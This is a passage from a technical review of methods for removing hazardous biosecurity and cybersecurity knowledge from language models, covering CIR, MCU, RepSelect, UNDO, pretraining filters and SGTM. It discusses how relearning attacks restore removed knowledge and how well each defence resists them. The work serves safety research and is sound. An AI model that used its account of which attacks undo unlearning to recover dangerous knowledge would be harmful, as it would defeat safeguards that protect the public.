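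FRP also scored three times as high as Selective Pruning on FRAG, moved the weights slightly less, and lost five times as many MMLU points, so FRAG doesn't predict the capability loss here. The retain set probably didn't represent everything MMLU tests, and Chen and colleagues ran this experiment without the retain penalty.

### Collapsing the shared directions

Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that damage to general ability makes unlearning reversible. They attacked 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B and compared each result with the same run at the point where its loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. The unlearning done before that point survived the attack, but the attack usually reversed any done afterwards.

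Their explanation is that ordinary unlearning breaks representations that many facts share. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly when measured by the similarity of the weight updates. An attacker who fine-tunes on other facts from the same field repairs the shared representations, which also restores the removed fact.

CIR filters these shared parts out of every update. It changes only the MLP modules, the blocks in each layer that hold much of the model's factual knowledge:

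1. It runs the forget set through the model and records the activations entering each module and the gradients arriving at its output.
2. It computes the mean and the leading principal components of both, 24 for activations and 36 for gradients.
3. On the next pass, it removes the mean and those components from each new activation and gradient.
4. It multiplies what remains of the two to get the weight update, and scales the update to a fixed length.
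5. It recomputes the components after every pass and stops when the loss on WikiText has risen by 0.1%.

Sondej and Yang first tried simpler filters on the Paris example. Blocking individual weights that would disturb other facts left disruption at 33% of the useful unlearning. Blocking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%, because the damage ran in stripes across the matrix. Principal components allow finer filtering, since a single row or column can carry several representations.

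CIR works with different unlearning losses. Sondej and Yang prefer MLP breaking, which makes each module's output on forget text perpendicular to its original output. They apply it in layers 6 to 12 of 32, so training can skip the later layers, and CIR takes under three GPU-seconds per fact.

They report that CIR reduced accuracy after an attack over 30 times as much as circuit breakers, the rerouting method, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. The paper's conference abstract gives 30 times for biosecurity but only 6 times for cybersecurity. These ratios are unstable because the lasting effect of circuit breakers was close to zero. Circuit breakers were also allowed 3% disruption, compared with 0.1% for CIR, because no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one point within the 0.1% limit.

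### Removing the shared directions from the loss

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested CIR and introduced their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They measured how unlearning and relearning move activations along each principal component. Unlearning mostly changed the leading components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the minor components survived relearning much better.

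A simplified model of training explains the difference. If σ² is the variance of the activations along a component, T the number of attack steps and c a constant, then:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

If an attack trains long enough to recover 95% of a change along one component, it recovers only about 3% of a change along a component with a hundredth of the variance. These figures come from a model in which training changes activations almost linearly, which is only roughly true.

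MCU applies this to the unlearning loss:

1. It runs the forget set through the original model and collects activations from the layers it will train.
2. It computes their mean and leading principal components, K directions in total.
3. At each training step, it removes those K directions from the current activations and, for MLP breaking, from the original ones too.
4. It computes the unlearning loss on what remains, so the pressure to forget falls mainly on minor components.

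CIR filters the weight update after the loss has been computed, so a developer can combine the two. Xiao and colleagues tested them on 144 biosecurity and 203 cybersecurity questions. The attacker fine-tuned for 100 passes on 80% of the facts, and the test used the other 20%. Accuracy on removed knowledge is the model's average probability for the correct option, and the relearning gap is how much the attack raised that accuracy. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.1% on MMLU, 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biosecurity. WikiText loss is relative to the original model's.

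| Topic | Method | MMLU | WikiText loss | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Relearning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | RMU | 52.8% | 1.207 | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| Cyber | MLP breaking | 61.8% | 1.132 | 27.3% | 55.8% | 28.4 |
| Cyber | MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 1.001 | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Cyber | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 1.001 | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
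| Cyber | MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 1.005 | 26.2% | 28.5% | 2.3 |
| Bio | RMU | 45.5% | 1.300 | 26.7% | 49.8% | 23.1 |
| Bio | MLP breaking | 58.7% | 1.364 | 29.9% | 58.8% | 28.9 |
| Bio | MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 1.001 | 22.1% | 29.7% | 7.6 |
| Bio | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 1.001 | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| Bio | MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 64.9% | 1.002 | 25.9% | 31.4% | 5.5 |

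These results, from a separate team, strongly support CIR. CIR made MLP breaking far more robust, and the model kept at least 99% of its above-chance MMLU accuracy on both topics. WikiText perplexity, the exponential of the loss, hardly changed. The unfiltered methods raised perplexity more than their relative losses suggest. If the original loss were 2, a relative loss of 1.3 would raise perplexity from about 7.4 to 13.5.

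MCU adds less than its relearning gaps suggest. On cybersecurity, it narrowed the gap by 11.3 points, but half of that came from a higher starting accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well, MCU still lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biosecurity. Reaching those matched points took more training steps with MCU, 208 instead of 96 on cybersecurity and 231 instead of 154 on biosecurity. MCU did little without CIR. Adding MCU to RMU on cybersecurity lowered accuracy after the attack by 0.7 points and MMLU by 3.5.

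A control experiment shows that the choice of direction matters. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 leading directions from the cybersecurity loss, then 32 middle ones, then 32 random ones. The relearning gaps were 5.7, 17.4 and 17.7, respectively, while MMLU scores stayed within half a point.

They also tried an attack that pulls the model's activations back towards those of the original model, which the attacker needs a copy of. Under this attack, the model with CIR and MCU reached 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biosecurity. On cybersecurity this attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, so it was a weaker test than intended.

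### SAM on the same test

Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM's gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of utility. Their results cover 18 pairs of runs with and without SAM, on the two hazardous topics and on a set of dates of twentieth-century events. SAM lowered accuracy after the attack in 14 pairs, by a fraction of a point to almost 15 points, and lowered MMLU in about two thirds.

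The largest improvement came from adding SAM to RMU with CIR on biosecurity, which reduced accuracy after the attack from 47.6% to 33.0% but also lowered MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%. On cybersecurity, the attack restored the accuracy of NPO with SAM to 57.7%, the original model's level. Fan and colleagues had found that the same combination clearly helped, but against much smaller attack budgets.

SAM does better on top of a selective update. On cybersecurity, SAM with MLP breaking and CIR beat MCU on accuracy after the attack, relearning gap and MMLU. On biosecurity, the same combination made relearning slightly easier than CIR alone did, so even this result isn't dependable. The MMLU comparisons are also rough, because Xiao and colleagues stopped the methods at different levels of WikiText loss. Two of the SAM results, for cybersecurity and for the dates, are identical in every column, so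 one is probably a copying mistake.

### Size or overlap

Overlap appears to be the main source of lost capability. Selective Pruning's update was 160 times the size of NPO's for the same utility, and CIR kept nearly all of a model's MMLU score while resisting an attack that undid RMU. Size still matters within any one direction, because doubling the change quadruples the squared disturbance to the layer's output. This helps explain why noise lowered the accuracy of Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers.

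*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) directly measured how much unlearning updates overlap with an attacker's. The method is CIR's successor and shrinks the leading components of the weight gradient instead of deleting them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components of the forget-set activations carried 36% of the activation variance on retain text. Within the leading components analysed, a simulated attacker put 34% of its weight update into those 50, compared with 33–41% for the four baselines and about 6% for RepSelect.

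Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on WikiText by the same small amount. Within that limit, RepSelect lowered the probability of the removed answers after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the baselines, and MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. A RepSelect run takes 5–20 minutes, while tuning a baseline takes a median of five hours. The five hours cover a whole search, though, and Sondej and colleagues also used 30 tuning trials for RepSelect.

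They also worked out which update forgets most for a given disturbance to retain text. Its length along each direction should be proportional to:

forgetting signal / variance on retain text

The best update has a length of 0.1 along a direction with a signal of 10 and a variance of 100, and a length of 1 along a direction with a signal of 1 and a variance of 1. It is therefore ten times longer along the direction with the weaker signal.

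Sondej and colleagues found that the leading biosecurity components encode broad ideas such as viruses, RNA and outbreaks, while the minor ones encode niche facts. Selective methods are designed to avoid the broad components, which should preserve the microbiology a nurse needs but also leaves that general knowledge available to an attacker. These methods are therefore much better suited to a developer who can list the dangerous facts than to one who wants to remove the whole field.

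## The compute needed to damage and re-distil a model

A developer who wants to remove a whole field of knowledge, but can't list its dangerous facts one by one, can damage every weight in the model and then rebuild the wanted abilities by distillation. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Here the teacher is an unlearned model, so its outputs contain little information about the removed topic. In small models, this method resists relearning almost as well as retraining without the forget data, but it takes a large share of the compute used to train the original model.

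### Matching an ideal model's outputs

Lee and colleagues first tested whether training a model on outputs could ever be enough. Their standard of comparison is an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the forget data. They used two settings:

- In the language setting, a model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Its oracle trained on the English alone.
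- In the arithmetic setting, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four operations alongside English text. Its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues then trained each original model to reproduce its oracle's output probabilities on both retain and forget text, until the difference was close to zero. They gave a randomly initialised model the same training. Both students now behaved like the oracle, but under a 500-step relearning attack, the student that started from the original model regained Korean or multiplication quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. This pattern held at each of the ten learning rates they tested, and when they took the attacker's best result across the rates at each point.

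The two students had the same teacher and the same training, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Matching the oracle suppressed the original model's knowledge of Korean without removing it. NPO, GradDiff and MaxEnt also train on outputs, so even a perfect output target would leave the model easy to restore. The result doesn't prove that output training can never remove knowledge, because each run lasted at most one pass through the data.

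### Distilling into fresh weights

Nobody has an oracle for a real model, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead. They applied GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialised student of the same size, using the unlabelled pretraining text. That text still included Korean, but the teacher's predictions on the Korean text were no longer much use for learning the language. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some resisted it almost as well as the oracle.

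Distilling from a poorly unlearned teacher produces a less robust student. On arithmetic, RMU cut accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62% and left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, while MaxEnt kept 80% and left 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU model was the least robust of the three.

The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But the distilled students trained for as many steps as the original models, so a developer who uses this recipe has to do a second pretraining run.

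### Damaging the weights only partly

Lee and colleagues' method UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces that compute by keeping part of the old model. After ordinary unlearning, it sets the student's starting weights to:

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

The student's starting weights are (1 − α)θ + αβN, where θ is the unlearned weights and N is random numbers of the kind used to initialise a new network. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model is removed, and β scales the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student is a fresh random network. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.02 and then has 0.06 times a random number added to it. The student is then trained by distillation from the undamaged unlearned model until it reaches 95% of that teacher's retain score or completes one pass through the pretraining data, whichever comes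 first.

The amount of shrinking matters much more than the noise. Lee and colleagues tried noise scales from 0.05 to 1 at several values of α, and the noise made a clear difference only at the lowest α. Shrinking without noise can also work, which is a little surprising because multiplying every weight by the same number destroys no information. The robustness must then come from the repair, which changes the weights a great deal while training the model to match a teacher that no longer shows the removed ability.

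### A target that compounds losses

The stopping rule compares the student with the teacher, which already scores below the original model. In arithmetic, the original model got 87.5% of additions and subtractions right, and MaxEnt lowered this to 79.5%. Distillation can stop when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's score, or 75.5%. That is 12 points below the original, a loss of almost 14%. The test has no 25% floor from guessing, so these percentages need no correction.

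The same rule is looser than it sounds when the score is a prediction error. MaxEnt raised the language model's error on English only slightly, from 4.936 to 4.990. If the 5% margin applies to 4.990, the student can stop at 5.239, and its perplexity could be about 35% higher than the original model's.

The figures for UNDO give the compute needed to reach a somewhat damaged model. Closing the remaining gap to the teacher would take longer, probably much longer, because training progress usually slows over time. Even a student that matched its teacher perfectly would keep whatever damage the base unlearning method had done.

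### Robustness bought with training steps

Lee and colleagues plot the tradeoff for values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, using the median of five runs. Their robustness scale is 0 for a model that only went through unlearning and 1 for a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. They measure compute as the number of distillation steps divided by the number of steps in that retraining.

In the language setting, robustness rises roughly in line with compute, and α = 0.2 already slows relearning noticeably. In arithmetic, robustness rises more steeply at first, but meaningful protection requires an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute.

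That saving is probably smaller in practice, because the teacher also has to process every batch during distillation. By the usual estimate, a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, so the teacher's forward pass adds about a third to each step. The arithmetic runs used the same batch size for pretraining and distillation, so 60–80% of the steps would mean 80–107% of the compute. In the language setting, however, a distillation step covered fewer passages than a pretraining step (240 against 400, going by the published settings), which more than offsets the teacher's added compute.

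So at full strength, UNDO's main advantage over retraining is that it needs far fewer labels. It saves compute at intermediate values of α, where it is also only moderately robust.

### Against SAM and RepNoise

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO at α = 0.6 with SAM and RepNoise, which they also applied on top of MaxEnt. They tried eight radii for SAM, from 0.001 to 0.1, and eight settings for RepNoise. For UNDO, they stopped distillation at eight retain thresholds to trace a curve.

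The ordinary unlearning methods looked good before any attack but deteriorated quickly under relearning. After 500 steps, SAM and RepNoise had also lost much of their effect. UNDO held up better than either on both tasks and came closest to the retrained model. It also beat UNDIAL, which uses distillation but never damages the weights. The comparison is published only as plots, so it supports the ranking better than the exact size of any gap.

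The methods used very different amounts of compute. MaxEnt ran for 10 steps in arithmetic and 100 in the language setting. UNDO at this α needed about 20% of the pretraining data in arithmetic, or roughly 200 steps, and about 35% in the language setting. SAM and RepNoise might not have closed the gap with longer runs, but the experiment did not test this.

### The test on Gemma-2-2B

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues turned to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and to the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Damage that the small models had recovered from was far too much for this one. They damaged Gemma by different amounts, with no added noise, and measured MMLU accuracy after distillation:

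| α | MMLU after distillation | Capability kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that produced the best small-model results, Gemma did no better than guessing on MMLU. Lee and colleagues used 40% of the MMLU questions, roughly 5,600, so sampling error would move a score by less than a point, which is too little to explain these falls.

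At the chosen setting of α = 0.25, UNDO made models unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU more resistant to relearning, on both topics and across four random seeds. The reported average drop in MMLU was 4.88%. UNDO was on the tradeoff frontier for biosecurity and competitive for cybersecurity, but other methods reached similar combinations of robustness and capability, so it no longer had the clear lead it had with the small models.

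Lee and colleagues varied the attacks' training text, its format and length, and the learning rate, and reported the best attack against each method. They ran every configuration against UNDO but only the most promising ones against all the other methods, so the test was, if anything, harder on UNDO. RepNoise resisted some attacks well but was much weaker against those that slightly shrank the weights first. Lee and colleagues also tried TAR, but in the time they spent on it they found no settings that kept reasonable capability.

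Lee and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in Gemma's original training. They also had no access to Google's training corpus, so they used a mixture of educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic chat data, which may have been narrower. The explanation is plausible and fits the way losses grew with α, but they did not test it by running a longer distillation.

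### What a full-size repair would take

At α = 0.6, the small models recovered after distillation on about 20–35% of their pretraining data. If Gemma needed the same share of its 2 trillion pretraining tokens, that would be 400–700 billion, or 1,300–2,300 times what Lee and colleagues used.

Each of their UNDO runs on Gemma took around seven hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU. This works out as follows:

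| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pretraining data | 20% | 35% |
| Tokens to distil on | 400 billion | 700 billion |
| Multiple of the 300-million-token run | 1,333 | 2,333 |
| Time at seven GPU-hours per 300 million tokens | 9,300 GPU-hours | 16,300 GPU-hours |
| Time on a server with eight GPUs | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the repair would cost roughly $28,000–49,000. Pretraining Gemma from scratch, which needs no teacher model, would take about 35,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. The repair would take between a quarter and a half of that compute.

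These figures assume that all seven hours went on distillation, that time grows in proportion to tokens, and that spreading the work over many GPUs loses no efficiency. The least certain assumption is that a two-billion-parameter model needs the same share of its corpus as models a tenth of its size. The share could well be lower, because Gemma's corpus is so large that a fifth of it may contain far more text than a repair needs. It could also be higher, because the small models had little capability to recover. The small language model's error of 4.94 on English means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 140 equally likely tokens.

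For a large developer, 16,000 GPU-hours is a minor expense, but the compute needed grows with both the size of the model and the length of its training. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 260 times as much, or 2.4–4.3 million GPU-hours. The distilled model would presumably still fall short of the teacher by up to 5%, because distillation stops once the gap is that small.

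### Filtering before pretraining

A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can leave dangerous text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from papers related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these keywords and are kept. The rest go to a small text classifier, which selects the ones to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more keywords.

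Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the training data took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. About 70% of those operations were used to prepare the classifier, mostly by having a large language model write training examples. This preparation takes a fixed amount of compute, so the percentage should fall for larger models.

The operation count leaves out time when the hardware is idle. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,900 GPU-hours, and judging by the operation count, they were idle for most of it. If training runs at 40% of the chip's peak speed, it takes about 22,000 GPU-hours, and the filtering run's GPU-hours equal about 13% of that. Keyword matching needs only ordinary processors, so a developer could easily reduce the GPU time.

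The next table shows capability and biosecurity knowledge for each combination of filters. "Strict" means keywords alone and "two-stage" means keywords plus classifier. The final phase is the last 50 billion tokens, which contain more high-quality and scientific text.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | MMLU | Capability kept | Average of four general tests | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, without visible options |
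|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9% | 100% | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strict | Strict | 43.2% | 91% | 55.5% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Strict | Two-stage | 44.8% | 99% | 57.9% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 43.9% | 95% | 57.4% | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Two-stage | Strict | 43.2% | 91% | 56.2% | 36.8% | 25.2% |

*Deep Ignorance* reports no observed loss of unrelated capability, and the four-test average supports that. But on MMLU, strict filtering throughout lost 9% of the original's above-chance accuracy. Part of that fall comes from MMLU's biology questions, and separate training runs also differ a little. The best combination lost almost nothing. These models are weak by current standards, though, and a loss that hardly shows at 45% might be easier to see in a stronger model.

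The biosecurity results depend on the test. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, so it dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models kept about half or more of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy. For the last column, each model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance.

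The main advantage of models pretrained on filtered data is their resistance to relearning. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned such models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and they withstood this more than ten times better than models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't raise their biosecurity scores, but it quickly undid representation rerouting.

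*Deep Ignorance* used one learning rate for the attacks behind its 10,000-step figure. When Rosati and colleagues searched over learning rates, their filtered model lasted only 126 steps. They used a different test and target score, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the 10,000-step figure evidently holds only for a particular kind of attack.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When *Deep Ignorance* put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding rerouting after training prevented this, but none of the defences held when an attacker combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

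The biggest drawback of filtering is timing, because it adds under 1% to compute only if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway. Applying it to a finished model means retraining from scratch, as does filtering out any dangerous topic the developer discovers later. UNDO can start from the finished model. *Deep Ignorance* says that Lee and colleagues worked with models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. This overlooks their test on Gemma, but UNDO lost its lead in that test, so the doubt about scale is fair.

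### Confining knowledge to part of the model

Strict filters discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The paper's alternative, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), keeps the unwanted text in the training data and confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards.

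In each layer, SGTM sets aside one attention head out of 32 and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP module. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

1. For text labelled as unwanted, it updates only the reserved part.
2. For text labelled as safe, it switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
3. For unlabelled text, it trains the whole model normally.

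At the end, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because unlabelled text on the unwanted topic mostly updates the reserved weights once they have begun to specialise. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The largest model tested, with 64 million parameters, learned only as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as ordinary training would from 2% or less of those tokens. Smaller models learned more from it.

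Shilov and colleagues do state their cost as a compute penalty, but it isn't a count of extra GPU time. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve that relates prediction error to training compute:

prediction error = a × (compute)^(−b)

The curve converts any model's error into the amount of ordinary training that would have produced it. A penalty of 5% means a model trained with SGTM does as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. The table gives the penalties for a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted topic. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environment.

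| Knowledge tested | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (culture, geography, history) | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology (unwanted) | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because every run had the same number of steps and the filtered models used more of them on general text. Elsewhere in the paper, Shilov and colleagues report a general penalty of 6% for SGTM.

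The 38% loss of effective compute is the most important figure. After SGTM, the model was as good at medicine, chemistry and environmental science as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute. On the same curve, making up the difference would take about 60% more training. The headline figure of 5% does not reflect this loss, and a developer who cares about those subjects would need much less extra compute with the weak filter. SGTM did remove slightly more biology than either filter, though, and it kept more of the adjacent subjects than the strict one.

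SGTM resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of biology and other text took 350 steps to bring the model's biology back to the level of an unfiltered model. The same attack took 350 steps against the strict filter, 325 against the weak one and only 50 against RMU. Each step used 260,000 tokens of biology, so the attack on SGTM used about 92 million, two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data.

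Some of that resistance might come from SGTM's slightly worse general ability. To check, Shilov and colleagues also attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general ability as the SGTM model. Later in the attack, the SGTM model relearned at about the same pace as the weakly filtered one, so SGTM's advantage comes mostly early on.

The evidence for SGTM's robustness is promising but comes from very small models. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to score meaningfully on tests such as WMDP, so all their results are based on prediction error. Like filtering, SGTM has to be in place before pretraining begins.

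### When the developer distils anyway

Lee and colleagues have a good reply to complaints about compute. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are less expensive to run, and for them the only extra work is to unlearn the teacher first. Lee and colleagues' unlearning run on Gemma took 90 steps, which is negligible compared with distilling on hundreds of billions of tokens.

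The argument works when a developer trains the student from random weights, using only the teacher's outputs. Other ways of distilling may lose the benefit. To save compute, a developer might start the student from an existing pretrained model or a cut-down copy of the teacher. The oracle experiment suggests that such a student could keep the dangerous knowledge in its starting weights, however well its outputs match the teacher's. A developer might also mix distillation with ordinary training on raw text. The student would then learn the removed topic from any dangerous documents in that text, so the developer would also need to filter them out.

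Distillation also protects only the student. If the developer releases the large teacher too, or someone steals it, the teacher can be restored as easily as any other unlearned model. The student inherits the damage that unlearning did to the teacher. RMU damaged Zephyr-7B far less than NPO did but produced the worst teacher in arithmetic, so a developer can't assume that the method with the smallest capability loss will give the most robust student.

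Nobody has yet distilled a large unlearned teacher into a smaller, randomly initialised student on a full-size corpus, which is the experiment the reply depends on. The closest evidence comes from the models with 100 and 300 million parameters, where teacher and student were the same size. The Gemma run tested a substitute that takes less compute, partially damaging the model and then repairing it very briefly.

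Unlearning the teacher first adds little compute for a developer that already plans a distillation and has its own pretraining corpus, so it is worth trying even if the gain in robustness turns out smaller than in the toy models. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model would have to run the whole repair just for the unlearning. For them, a selective method such as CIR is a far better place to start.

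## Fluency and benign science, which average scores miss

Models unlearned with CIR kept at least 99% of their above-chance MMLU accuracy. That is reassuring about most subjects, but MMLU has 57 of them and only a few are close to biological weapons. If accuracy falls by 30 points in four subjects and stays the same in the other 53, the subject average falls by:

30 × 4 / 57 ≈ 2.1 points

The score falls even less if the evaluator weights every question equally. Four subjects of 100 questions each, the smallest size in MMLU, make up 400 of about 14,000 questions, so the fall is 0.9 points.

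Adding SAM to NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by two points. The same drop could come from slightly worse performance in every subject or from a loss of 28 points in each of four subjects.

### Scores for single subjects

In 2024, Li and colleagues published separate scores for CUT, the early form of RMU, on the MMLU subjects closest to their two targets, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The share of the score kept after unlearning is corrected for guessing.

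| Subject | Zephyr-7B before | After | Share kept | Yi-34B before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 98% | 88.2% | 81.9% | 90% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 0% | 56.6% | 27.7% | 9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 88% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 64% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 66% | 84.0% | 46.0% | 36% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 96% | 72.9% | 69.0% | 92% |

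After unlearning, Zephyr did no better than guessing on virology, but this lowers an average over subjects by only half a point. The three-point fall in college computer science probably amounts to about three questions and could be due to chance. Yi-34B, the stronger model, lost more in three of the four subjects.

When Li and colleagues later replaced CUT with RMU, scores again held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security.

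Other fields have the same problem. Li and colleagues also used CUT to remove whole MMLU subjects from Zephyr. Removing international and professional law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, and removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics hardly affected mathematics (34.6% to 33.5%), but Zephyr's accuracy there was already so low that it could not fall much further.

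### Why ordinary biology suffers

The biosecurity forget set consists of the PubMed papers that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. Most of the text in these papers is legitimate science about genes, proteins and cell cultures. The forget loss applies to all of it, so the model also gets worse at the ordinary vocabulary around the dangerous parts. Dangerous and benign knowledge also share internal representations. Sondej and colleagues found broad ideas such as viruses and RNA in the leading components of biosecurity text, which most unlearning methods act on.

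A retain set could counteract this, but WikiText contains little biology, so the retain loss barely rises when the model loses biology knowledge. Li and colleagues collected a retain set of general biology papers, excluding the forget papers and their keywords. They used WikiText instead, but released the biology set for others to try.

For cybersecurity, their own retain set would not have solved the problem. They built the forget set from GitHub text, using search terms such as "network sniffing" and "dynamic analysis", which also describe what defenders do. The search terms for the retain set covered databases, operating systems and web development, but not defensive security.

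### Accuracy by distance from the target

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage spreads. They built their test in four steps:

1. A language model named the topic of each WMDP-Bio question, which gave 584 topics.
2. A search tool ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each topic.
3. The language model wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article.
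4. They compared the original and unlearned models on the resulting 352,961 questions, sorted by distance from the target.

The ripple effect at distance x is the average, over all topics at that distance, of:

original model's accuracy − unlearned model's accuracy

For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles are mostly about other influenza viruses. Articles ranked 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, those ranked 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 are unrelated. The search sometimes makes mistakes, and the nearest article it finds to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about a music album of the same name.

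Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all of them did the most damage close to the target. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. TAR and GradDiff lost a lot of accuracy at every distance, so their damage reached well beyond biology. Methods that forgot more near the target also tended to do more damage far away. ELM and RMU each had nearly the same curve on the other models tested, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the method.

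One weakness is that the correct answer is B or C in 82% of the questions, so a model that always chose C would score 44%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias cancels out because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model tends to choose when it guesses, and a damaged model may well default to one letter.

They also found much lower accuracy on the WMDP questions than on the nearest Wikipedia topics, and concluded that current methods suppress particular test items more than concepts. I'd expect some of that gap even from ideal unlearning, because WMDP asks about specialist, hazardous material, while Wikipedia articles mostly contain general facts that a developer wants to keep.

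### Robust methods without biology scores

SAM and its variants, BECON, SpecDef, FRP, CIR, MCU, RepSelect and UNDO appear to have no published scores on benign biology. Their papers mostly report overall MMLU scores or loss on encyclopaedia text. This is a serious gap, because the list includes the methods with the best tradeoffs. CIR and its relatives are designed to leave shared representations alone, so they may well harm benign biology less than RMU does, but nobody seems to have measured this. SpecDef hardly changes a model's outputs, so its biology score should be close to that of the unlearning method applied before it.

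The *RippleBench* curve is especially important for TAR because the main MMLU scores in TAR's paper leave out the subjects closest to the removed topic. The 12.6 points TAR lost in the biosecurity experiment were therefore all in more distant subjects. *RippleBench* also covers RepNoise, rerouting and RMU with LAT. Other evidence shows that SGTM's loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science was far larger than its general loss, and that RNA restored performance in college biology on one model. However, RNA also seemed to speed up relearning.

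### SUITE: question form, names and nearby topics

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a finer test of the boundary, called SUITE. It covers four topics about historical events and public figures, so it contains no hazardous biology. For the Challenger disaster, it looks for over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge outside the forget set, with four kinds of question:

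- Question form: a question worded like a forget question but about something else, such as how many seconds a sprinter took to finish a race.
- Names: a question that shares a word with the topic, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor.
- Nearby topics: sixteen tiers, from other facts about the shuttle Challenger (tier 0), through the Columbia disaster, to much more distant subjects.
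- General knowledge: questions from unrelated fields.

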